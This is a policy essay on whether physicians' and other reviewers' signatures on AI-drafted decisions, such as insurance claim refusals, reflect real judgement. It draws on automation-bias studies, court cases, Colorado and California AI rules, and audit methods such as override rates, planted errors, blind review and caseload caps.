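The Hyatt Regency disaster shows that an engineer can seal drawings without properly supervising the work, even at a reputable firm. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same rods. A later change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm put its review stamp on the revised drawings, but nobody there had calculated whether the connections would hold. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, had left the work to the project engineer,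 Daniel Duncan. Missouri revoked both men's licences, and in 1988 an appeals court upheld the discipline. Delegating the work did not relieve Gillum of responsibility for drawings under his seal. The board could establish these failures because the walkways had collapsed and engineers could recalculate the load, but a wrongful insurance refusal rarely leaves such clear evidence.

### What it costs to read the files

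If physicians spent ten minutes on each file instead of 72 seconds, the insurer would need about 83 of them instead of ten. At $300,000 a year per physician, the annual cost would rise from $3 million to about $25 million, or from $3 to $25 per claim. The insurer therefore saves about $22 on each claim that a physician signs without careful reading.

Cigna faced a similar calculation. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a medical director reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Reviewing each claim individually would probably have cost more than that, so it would have been cheaper to keep paying for the tests.

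An enforced duty to read would thus work like a tax on small refusals. The insurer would approve cheap claims automatically, so those patients would benefit even though no physician would judge their cases. Refusing expensive treatment can easily save more than $25, so the insurer might hire the reviewers for those claims.

### How control moves while the signature stays

Even with enough time, a physician may choose not to study the file. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why with a model of a principal who has the right to choose a project and an agent who can recommend one. Either can learn which projects are good, but this takes effort. Some projects are so bad that nobody would pick a project without knowing which are good.

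Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns which project is best for her, and *e* the probability that the agent learns which is best for him. There are three possible results:

- If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her.
- If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because it is better than nothing. It is worth α*B* to her, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.
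- If neither is informed, nothing happens and she gets zero.

If becoming informed with probability *E* costs her *c*(*E*), her expected payoff is

*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − *c*(*E*).

When she learns something, she gains *B* but gives up the *e*α*B* she could have expected from following the agent. Her gain per unit of *E* is therefore *B*(1 − *e*α), and she stops learning when the effort of the next unit would outweigh that gain. She learns less when the agent is better informed or when his interests agree more with hers. She always has formal authority, but the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

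In the full model, the agent also chooses how much to learn, and he tries harder when the principal is less likely to overrule him. An AI system's effort does not depend on this incentive, so its *e* can be a fixed number. For a physician who signs AI drafts, setting *B* = 1 and *c*(*E*) = *E*²/2 gives *E* = 1 − *e*α. The numbers below are invented.

| AI's knowledge (*e*) | Agreement (α) | Physician informs herself (*E*) | AI's draft settles the claim | Average value of decisions (best = 1) |
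|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 70% | 15% | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 36% | 51% | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 86% | 0.91 |

The physician signs every approved draft in all three rows, while the AI's share of real authority rises from 15% to 86%. In this model, the share rises because she has less and less to gain from opening the file, not because she is lazy or biased.

The AI in the middle row is better than the one in the first row, but the physician checks its work so much less that the decisions get slightly worse. This saves her effort but harms the claimants a little.

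Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) study this trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation chooses whether a human or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but a human without authority has little reason to learn about the case. They find that an organisation that needs the human's effort is more likely to give her the authority. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, so that she has a reason to stay informed. An employer choosing between the AIs in the first two rows of the table would likewise get better decisions with the weaker one. But the AI in the third row beats both, and few employers would turn it down to keep their staff attentive. A sign-off law would then still require a human's signature, even though the AI in effect made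 the decision.

A penalty can restore some control, depending on what triggers it. Suppose the physician in the third row expects to lose 0.5 whenever she signs a file she has not studied. Her gain from studying rises by 0.5, and she studies about 60% of files instead of 10%. If she loses 0.5 only when an unstudied file turns out badly, which happens about a tenth of the time, she studies only about 15%. Bad results become rarer as AI improves, so punishing them does less to make people study the files. The penalty has to fall on the failure to study, which is much harder to prove.

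### Whether reviewers correct the machine

The model assumes that a physician who studies the file will reach her own view. Experiments give reason to doubt this. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policies from around the world with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies assign them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed, because operators have caught automated errors in some studies and researchers are learning which designs help operators.

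In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with correct recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large.

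All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the recommendations. The trial was small and used written cases. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone. But it does suggest that the AI literacy that European law relies on is not enough protection.

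Pathologists did better in *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025). The 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice made them abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse. Unlike a physician who opens a finished draft, these pathologists had already formed their own view to compare with the advice.

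The World Economic Forum article also cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they could have checked the relevant information. Success rates therefore vary widely with the task, so a regulator cannot assume that a qualified reviewer will catch any particular share of an AI's mistakes.

Reviewers may also get worse over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) published some of the first clinical evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Physicians there still performed some colonoscopies without AI. The share of these in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced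 to 22.4% in the three months after. The physicians were experienced, and the comparison covered 1,443 patients.

The fall is large for such a short time, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could not rule out that the patients or the workload changed when the AI was introduced. It is also unclear whether the physicians had lost skill or had merely become less attentive without the highlights. The difference hardly matters to a patient whose physician misses a growth, but lost attention may be easier to restore than lost skill.

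The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, like the manual flying that airlines require of pilots. This practice would leave less time for review. If each of the insurer's physicians decided 20 claims a day without a draft, at ten minutes each, she would have about 44 seconds for each of the other 380.

### Who takes the blame

A person who signs off on a decision she cannot control may still be punished for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology and its makers at that person's expense. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the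 operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was at least partly at fault. They also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive during long, uneventful trips.

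The insurer's physicians are in a similar position. If the AI errs on 2% of a million claims and the physicians catch half of the errors, each of the ten physicians signs 1,000 wrong decisions a year. When one of those decisions causes serious harm, the file contains her name but not that of the manager who decided that ten physicians were enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if she has sufficient power, knowledge and self-control. Their conditions support the stronger conclusion that a physician with 72 seconds per claim may bear little moral responsibility for a particular mistake, even if a medical board holds her to account for it. She might still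 be to blame for accepting the workload.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the rule works because of this exposure. An employee who refuses to sign because she is uncomfortable may sound difficult, but a manager must take a physician seriously when she refuses because she could lose her licence. Any replacement would face the same risk. The threat of punishment also lets her object without accusing anyone of bad faith. Engineers who refuse to seal a drawing rely on the same argument.

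How well sign-off works depends on how the risk of punishment for signing compares with the risk of refusing. Suppose a physician's licence is worth $3 million in future earnings. If she refuses to sign at the insurer's pace, she has a 50% chance of losing her job, and finding another would take six months and cost her $150,000. Refusing therefore costs her $75,000 on average. On money alone, she should refuse only if signing carries more than a 2.5% chance of losing her licence. The physicians whom ProPublica named had apparently judged their risk to be lower than that, or had not thought about it. Protection from dismissal would lower the threshold, and so would an agreement among all ten physicians to refuse.

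Fear of blame can also lead a physician to defer to the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A physician who expects such treatment is safest when she agrees with the AI, whether or not she has read the file.

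Lawmakers can reduce this danger by deciding who is penalized for a hurried review. Arizona's abandoned clause on unprofessional conduct would have punished the clinician who skipped the review, but the bill did not limit the workload an insurer could give her. California fines the health plan, which controls the staffing, but the physician's name and telephone number are on the letter to the provider. A law could hold the physician personally responsible and also cap the number of refusals she may sign in a day. A cap of 48 would give her ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and she could decline to sign a forty-ninth without having to argue with her manager.

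## Testing whether a signature reflects a decision

A cap of 48 refusals a day allows a physician ten minutes for each, but she could sign all 48 in five minutes. To enforce a duty to decide, someone has to infer from records whether she judged the claims herself. American courts have made this kind of inference for more than 30 years about lawyers who sign debt-collection letters and lawsuits.

### Lawyers who did not read the file

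People take a demand for payment more seriously when it comes from a lawyer. US law therefore forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a lawyer sent a letter, and courts have read this to mean that the lawyer who signs must be meaningfully involved in the case. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a woman who owed $9.42 received form letters with a lawyer's printed signature. The lawyer had approved the wording but had not looked at her file. The appeals court held that the letters were misleading, even though he was a real lawyer and had authorised the signature.

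In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), the evidence was more precise. The law firm's software showed that a lawyer had spent about four seconds on a lawsuit before approving it, and that he had reviewed 673 lawsuits that day. At four seconds each, they would have taken him 45 minutes. The firm relied on checks by its software and its other staff, but the judge ruled that the lawyer himself had to form a judgement. (An appeals court later sent the case back on the question of whether Bock had suffered an injury that allowed him to sue, and the judge held that he had.)

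The number of signatures can be evidence even without a log. In 2014, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 138,000 lawsuits in two years. That is more than 276 a day over 500 eight-hour working days, or at most 104 seconds per lawsuit. The firm settled for $3.1 million. A regulator could calculate from the number of signatures alone that the hypothetical insurer's physicians have only 72 seconds per claim.

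The Bureau lost a similar case against another firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, in 2018. The firm's lawyers had not reviewed each account before a letter went out, but the judge found them meaningfully involved because they had helped design and supervise the process. The insurer could likewise argue that its physicians had chosen the guidelines behind the AI's drafts and audited the results. Doing so would give the physicians real authority over the system, though not over any particular patient's claim.

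A collector can also avoid the problem by disclosing the lack of review. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), an appeals court accepted a letter on a law firm's stationery because it said clearly that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's human review was real. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers its software flagged for fraud, and the drivers challenged the closures under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European rule on solely automated decisions. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, which a lower court had accepted in 2021.

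The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and had not given the drivers a proper chance to respond before closing their accounts. It concluded that the human role was little more than a "purely symbolic act". The court did not have to establish what any reviewer had been thinking, because Uber held the records and had failed to show that the review was meaningful.

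### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has written a similar approach into law. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, SB 26-189, replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and applies to important decisions, including those on jobs and loans, from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the state dropped the older law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and its annual impact assessments. Under the new act, deployers must tell people that they use AI, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer human review on request where commercially reasonable.

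These duties apply if an AI output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a human review every output does not by itself exempt a company from the law.

The state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume material influence if the AI ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, had enough time and the authority to do so, and had expertise in the subject.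 These requirements are close to the conditions for real authority.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate, and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. The employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

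The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two options. Under the stricter one, any factor with more than a minimal effect would count, and a deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under the other, an output could count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The evidence that Staney lists from the adopted text is closer to the second option. Such evidence is easier for employers to produce, but it mainly shows what a manager looked at, not how much the score influenced her decision.

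Both August options applied the presumption only when the decision matched the AI's output, and the October draft did the same, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). In the adopted hiring example, seeing the score appears to be enough to trigger the presumption. A decision that departs from the output now helps the employer rebut the presumption, so the employer has a reason to collect a few such decisions.

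Even so, the presumption solves a problem that weakened New York City's hiring law, under which a regulator has to show how much weight each employer gave its software. In Colorado, the regulator has to show only that the decision-maker saw the output, and missing records then count against the employer. But the regulator still needs to discover that AI was involved, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) warns that recruiters may use public AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

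The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. If a similar law covered insurance claims, the insurer could exploit this exclusion by deleting the recommendation from each AI draft and having the system write a "summary" that mentioned only the facts favouring refusal. The physician would still be following the AI, and the regulator would have to argue about what the summary left out.

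The insurer might not bother to rebut the presumption, because the law does not forbid AI influence. Suppose it refuses 100,000 claims a year and 5% of those patients ask for human review. At $25 for a ten-minute review, this would cost $125,000, while having physicians study all one million claims would add about $22 million. The insurer would do better to send the notices and leave physicians at 72 seconds per claim. Patients would learn that AI had influenced the decision, and those who asked could get a fresh judgement, since Staney reports that AI may not assist in the requested review. On all other claims, a signature would be no better evidence than before that a physician had made the decision.

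Business groups consider even these duties too heavy. AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders, objected that companies might have two months or less to build compliance programmes with qualified reviewers, training and access to the primary evidence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The Attorney General had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise is not binding.

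### When Colorado can enforce its rules

The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General must issue a formal opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also paused enforcement. Under an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules' final adoption to ask for an injunction against the law. If that period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. The Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from investigation and penalties for violations up to that day. Employers must comply from 1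 January, but the state may never be able to punish violations in the first weeks or months.

Enforcement will be lenient even after that. According to Barnes & Thornburg, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and until the end of 2030 he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. An employer can rewrite its notices in that time, but it cannot review the applications of people it has already rejected as though no decision had been made.

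### California's tests of human involvement

California's privacy rules, which businesses must follow from the same day, apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The insurer's physicians would easily meet the knowledge and authority requirements, so a dispute would be about whether they had analysed anything.

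The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to move closer to California's standard, because Colorado's threshold is much lower. California's standard also gives a business a reason to pay for real review, since a business that gives its reviewers enough time and information can avoid the duties altogether. But the business has an equally strong reason to claim falsely that its review is real, and California has no presumption like Colorado's that would make it produce the evidence.

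From July 2027, a separate California law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. A human must check the system's output against other information. As with other rules against relying "solely" on a machine, a minimal check might be enough to comply, such as a glance at one attendance record.

### What agreement with the AI can prove

Under all these laws, a regulator still needs evidence of independent judgement. One possible source is the override rate, because physicians who decide for themselves should sometimes disagree with the AI.

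Suppose each claim has a yes-or-no answer, the AI is right 95% of the time, and a physician working alone is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of claims and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so they agree on 86%.

Now suppose the insurer's records show 99.5% agreement. Let *A*₀ be the agreement expected from independent decisions, *A* the agreement in the records, and *r* the share of claims that physicians rubber-stamp. Rubber-stamped claims always agree with the AI, so

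*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*A*₀, which gives *r* = (*A* − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀).

With *A* = 99.5% and *A*₀ = 86%, *r* is 13.5/14, or about 96%.

The physician and the AI may make some of the same mistakes, which would raise the expected agreement. But if these accuracy figures are correct, the two would still disagree on 5% of claims even if the physician made every mistake the AI made, and the estimate would fall only to 90%.

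The bigger problem is that the accuracy figures often come from testing physicians on difficult cases, while an insurer's claims may be mostly routine ones that any physician or AI would decide the same way. The next table assumes that these figures apply only to the difficult claims, and that the AI and the physician always agree on the rest.

| Share of claims that are difficult | Expected agreement without rubber-stamping | Rubber-stamping implied by 99.5% agreement |
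|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 96% |
| 20% | 97.2% | 82% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 3% | 99.6% | None |

The same records could therefore come from physicians who hardly ever decide or from physicians who always do. To tell them apart, the regulator needs to know how often physicians who have not seen the AI's drafts disagree with it on this insurer's claims. Suppose physicians decide a random 1% of the claims, or 10,000, blind. At $25 each, this costs $250,000. If the true agreement rate is 99.3%, the sample will contain about 70 disagreements, and the regulator can estimate the rate to within roughly 0.16 percentage points, which is just enough to distinguish it from 99.5%.

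Even with a good baseline, the formula does not measure how many files went unread. A physician who studies the 20 difficult claims in her daily 400 and quickly signs off on the other 380 will disagree with the AI on about three, for an agreement rate of 99.3%. The 5% row predicts the same rate for someone who studies every claim. If she picked the right 20, her patients have lost little by her not studying the rest.

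High agreement can also have a good cause. A physician may read the file, see that the AI found a guideline she missed, and change her mind. She may also defer to a wrong draft through automation bias. Both raise agreement above the blind baseline, and the override rate does not show which one occurred.

A regulator should not set a minimum override rate either. If physicians in the original example always followed their own first judgement, accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%, because about two thirds of their overrides would be wrong. A minimum is also cheap to game. To lower agreement from 99.5% to 99.3%, the insurer needs another 2,000 overrides a year. It could tell its physicians to approve 2,000 claims worth $100 each that the AI had recommended refusing, at a cost of $200,000. Blind review of the overridden claims could reveal this, because in the example about 32% of genuine overrides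 are right, compared with only 5% of overrides made on randomly chosen claims.

### Recording a judgement first

The insurer's software could hide the AI's draft until the physician has entered her own decision, which is the evidence that Colorado's stricter August option would have accepted. Comparing that decision with her final one would show how often she changes her mind after seeing the draft and how often she ends up agreeing with it.

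It may also help her think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than designs that displayed the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer that adopts one should expect complaints.

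A physician in a hurry can enter any decision to make the draft appear. If the AI recommends approving 90% of claims and she always enters "approve", her first decisions will match its recommendations 90% of the time. An auditor can detect this by checking whether she enters "refuse" more often on the claims the AI would refuse. A physician who pastes the file into another AI system on her phone and copies its answer is much harder to detect.

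Reading every file first would take the same ten minutes per claim as any other serious review. The software could instead hide the draft on a random 1% of claims. Each physician would then spend 40 minutes a day on four such claims, leaving about 67 seconds for each of the others. But she would recognize the four because they had no draft, so the results would show how well she decides without AI, not whether she reads the file when given a finished draft.

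### Planted errors

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by showing them fake threats. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener flags it, a message then explains that the image was a test. The insurer could likewise alter some of its AI's drafts, for example by writing that a patient had never tried physiotherapy when the file records six months of it. The system would have to withdraw the altered draft before a letter went out.

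Planting errors in drafts measures what physicians do when they don't know they are being tested, and it needs few cases. Suppose a physician catches 80% of the planted errors in the files she studies. In 50 altered drafts, she would find about 40 errors if she studied every file and about four if she studied a tenth of them. At one altered draft per 100 claims, she would see 50 within 13 working days.

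Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A physician who reviews an AI with a 2% error rate has a similar problem, which gets worse as the AI makes fewer errors.

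The results from airports are less encouraging. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) concluded that individual screeners' scores are reliable only when they combine a lot of data and draw on a large, representative image library. Screeners who do well on planted images may also miss real threats. In 2015, after American airports had used the software for years, the press reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, so they do not measure the X-ray screeners alone.

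An insurer that writes its own test cases has a reason to make them easy. Its physicians could learn to look for the usual mistakes, or run each draft through a second AI that compares it with the file. A regulator could plant the errors itself and change them often, though it would need medical staff and access to the insurer's software. Planted errors also have to be unmistakable, or nobody could grade the test. They can show that a physician read the file, but they are weaker evidence of how she would judge a patient whose need for surgery is debatable.

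### Blind second decisions

A second physician can test the first physician's judgement on those harder claims by deciding them again from the file, without seeing the AI's draft or the first decision. European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, although the second sometimes knows the first's reading.

The most useful claims are those on which the second physician and the AI disagree. With the accuracy figures used above, a first physician who decided independently would side with the second physician on about 36% of these, while one who rubber-stamps the AI's draft would never do so. Routine claims don't affect the comparison because everyone agrees on them. If 5% of claims are difficult, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 70 such disagreements, and an independent first physician should side with the second on about 25 of them. If the number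 is zero or one, the insurer has a lot to explain, even allowing for physicians who were persuaded by a good draft.

The insurer can game this test by choosing easy claims for the sample, so the regulator should pick the claims at random after the decisions are final. The insurer could also hire second physicians who secretly consult the same AI. Hiring physicians from outside the company and having them work on computers without AI would make this harder.

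Getting a second decision on 10,000 claims a year again costs about $250,000, or 25 cents for each of the insurer's million claims. Requiring one on every claim would cost $25 million. AI makes this kind of expense harder to defend. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to send most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. This cut readings by 44%, and at least as many cancers were found. A screening programme that kept the second radiologist only to test the first would need a reason other than finding more cancers today.

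### Limits on caseload

A cap on caseload removes the main reason for not forming a judgement, though it does not reveal whether anyone formed one. American laboratories have worked under such a cap for decades. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide to examine cervical smears at great speed, and that they missed cancers. Congress passed a law the following year. Federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides a day, which allows 4.8 minutes each over eight hours, and laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that appear normal.

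A regulator can check a cap on signatures by counting them, and an insurer cannot get around the cap by adding a few overrides. But the insurer could pay its physicians by the claim, so that they finish 48 in an hour and work elsewhere for the rest of the day. If the regulator then required a minimum time per file, the insurer could use a timer to keep each file open for ten minutes while the physician does something else. If the regulator required written reasons, the insurer could have an AI write them.

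Gaming a cap this way saves the insurer less than gaming the other tests, because it still needs about 83 physicians to sign a million claims at 48 a day. Stopping those physicians from reading the claims gains it little unless it also pays them for fewer hours. A cap is therefore the hardest of these measures to fake, but also the most expensive, at about $22 million a year.

The pressure to relax a cap grows as machines get better. Some laboratories use an imaging system that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal. If a technician looks only at those parts, American regulators count it as half a slide, so the technician can examine up to 200 a day.

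## Procurement and purchase records

Purchase records are one way for a regulator to find out that an organisation uses AI. Caseload caps and planted errors help only after the regulator knows this. When an organisation buys an AI system, its accountants and the seller both hold documents about the purchase, which staff usually write for ordinary business reasons before anyone suspects a problem.

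### What each document reveals

If the hypothetical insurer bought its AI system from a vendor, the first record is the tender, in which the insurer describes what it wants and invites offers. A tender for software that lets ten physicians handle a million claims is good evidence that the insurer planned to delegate. A more cautious insurer would get the same product by asking for "decision support", and its tender would not reveal the plan.

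The contract shows what the system could do and when it became available, but not whether it made any decisions. The date can still help an investigator. If the insurer employed 83 physicians the year before that date and ten the year after, with the same number of claims, the investigator has good reason to ask what replaced the other 73.

An invoice shows how many drafts the AI produced if the vendor charges by use, but not if it charges a flat annual fee. At $0.50 a draft, a bill for $500,000 means a million drafts, or one for every claim. But a physician who studies the file and then asks for the AI's view generates the same 50-cent charge as one who signs the draft unread, so the invoice fails Holmstrom's test for an informative signal.

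The licence count shows how many people could open the system. Ten physician licences and a million drafts imply 72 seconds of physician time per claim, even if the insurer's written policy requires careful review. The count can be evidence of hurried review but not of careful review, because 83 licences would not prove that 83 physicians were reading the drafts.

The record of which software modules the insurer enabled comes closest to showing conduct, since business software often lets customers turn features on and off. If the insurer enabled a module that lets physicians sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's did, it will struggle to claim that its physicians considered each case. A module that hides the draft until the physician has entered her own decision suggests that she did consider the case. Investigators need the history of these settings, because the insurer can change them just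 before an inspection.

### What a public buyer can demand

Before signing a contract, a buyer can also demand logs, access for auditors, an override function and a way to move its data to another vendor. Governments buy enough software to have a good chance of getting these terms, and they often don't need a new law to do so.

The main US federal policy is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget also known as M-25-22. It covers most agencies' AI contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, but not intelligence agencies or national security systems. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and give it the time and access to run its own tests. The agency must choose the test data, and the vendor should not be able to see it.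 Contracts also need terms that make it affordable to switch vendors, such as the right to take data and models elsewhere.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to insurance, credit or a job. Where practicable, the agency must disclose in the tender if it plans such a use or considers one reasonably likely. A federal tender can therefore show how far the agency expects to rely on AI. But the agency makes that judgement itself, much as employers do under New York City's hiring law.

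Contracts for high-impact AI must also secure the minimum practices in a companion memo, M-25-21. According to National Law Review, these include safeguards for human intervention, appeals for the people affected, and a duty to stop using systems that do not comply. Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that another OMB memo, from December 2025, requires agencies to collect documents from vendors about how they trained a model and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. Those documents do not cover the official who will sign the model's output.

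In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, drafted a contract clause on AI. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract within 30 days of winning it. Systems would have needed a means of human intervention and an audit trail that summarised their intermediate steps. The government would have been able to test them at any time and suspend their use.

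The same draft barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's policies. A vendor's ban on using its model for medical decisions without human review might therefore have been unenforceable against a government customer. Buyers use their leverage to pursue their own aims, which may not include keeping humans in control.

After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June 2026. It dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The new draft covers only large language models that process government data, and gives contractors 120 days from the start of work to disclose them unless the contract sets another date, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Neither Venable's summary of the changes nor the one in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues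 Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions the human-oversight paragraph. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August, the day PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, called some of its duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may have no contract with the firms that use their models, and so no reason to accept the government's terms.

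### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Many American cities and counties ask AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, performance and governance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, wrote the form. Vendors generally have to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from one to three on several topics and settled their disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose, with 16 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. Twenty-one FactSheets lacked performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such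 as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so a city could not compare their products.

The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, and vendors told the researchers that they used the forms to attract customers. A frank account of a product's failures would be bad advertising, and competitors could read it too. Vendors may therefore disclose less on the forms than they would tell a buyer in private. Some interviewees valued the FactSheet mainly as the start of a conversation, which suits a city with the staff to ask follow-up questions.

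Someone investigating delegation may learn more from vendors' advertising than from their technical answers. One vendor claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer attracted by that figure probably expects its staff to spend much less time on each report, although some of the time saved may be typing rather than thinking. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, which is a promise about the customer's employees, whose workload the vendor does not control.

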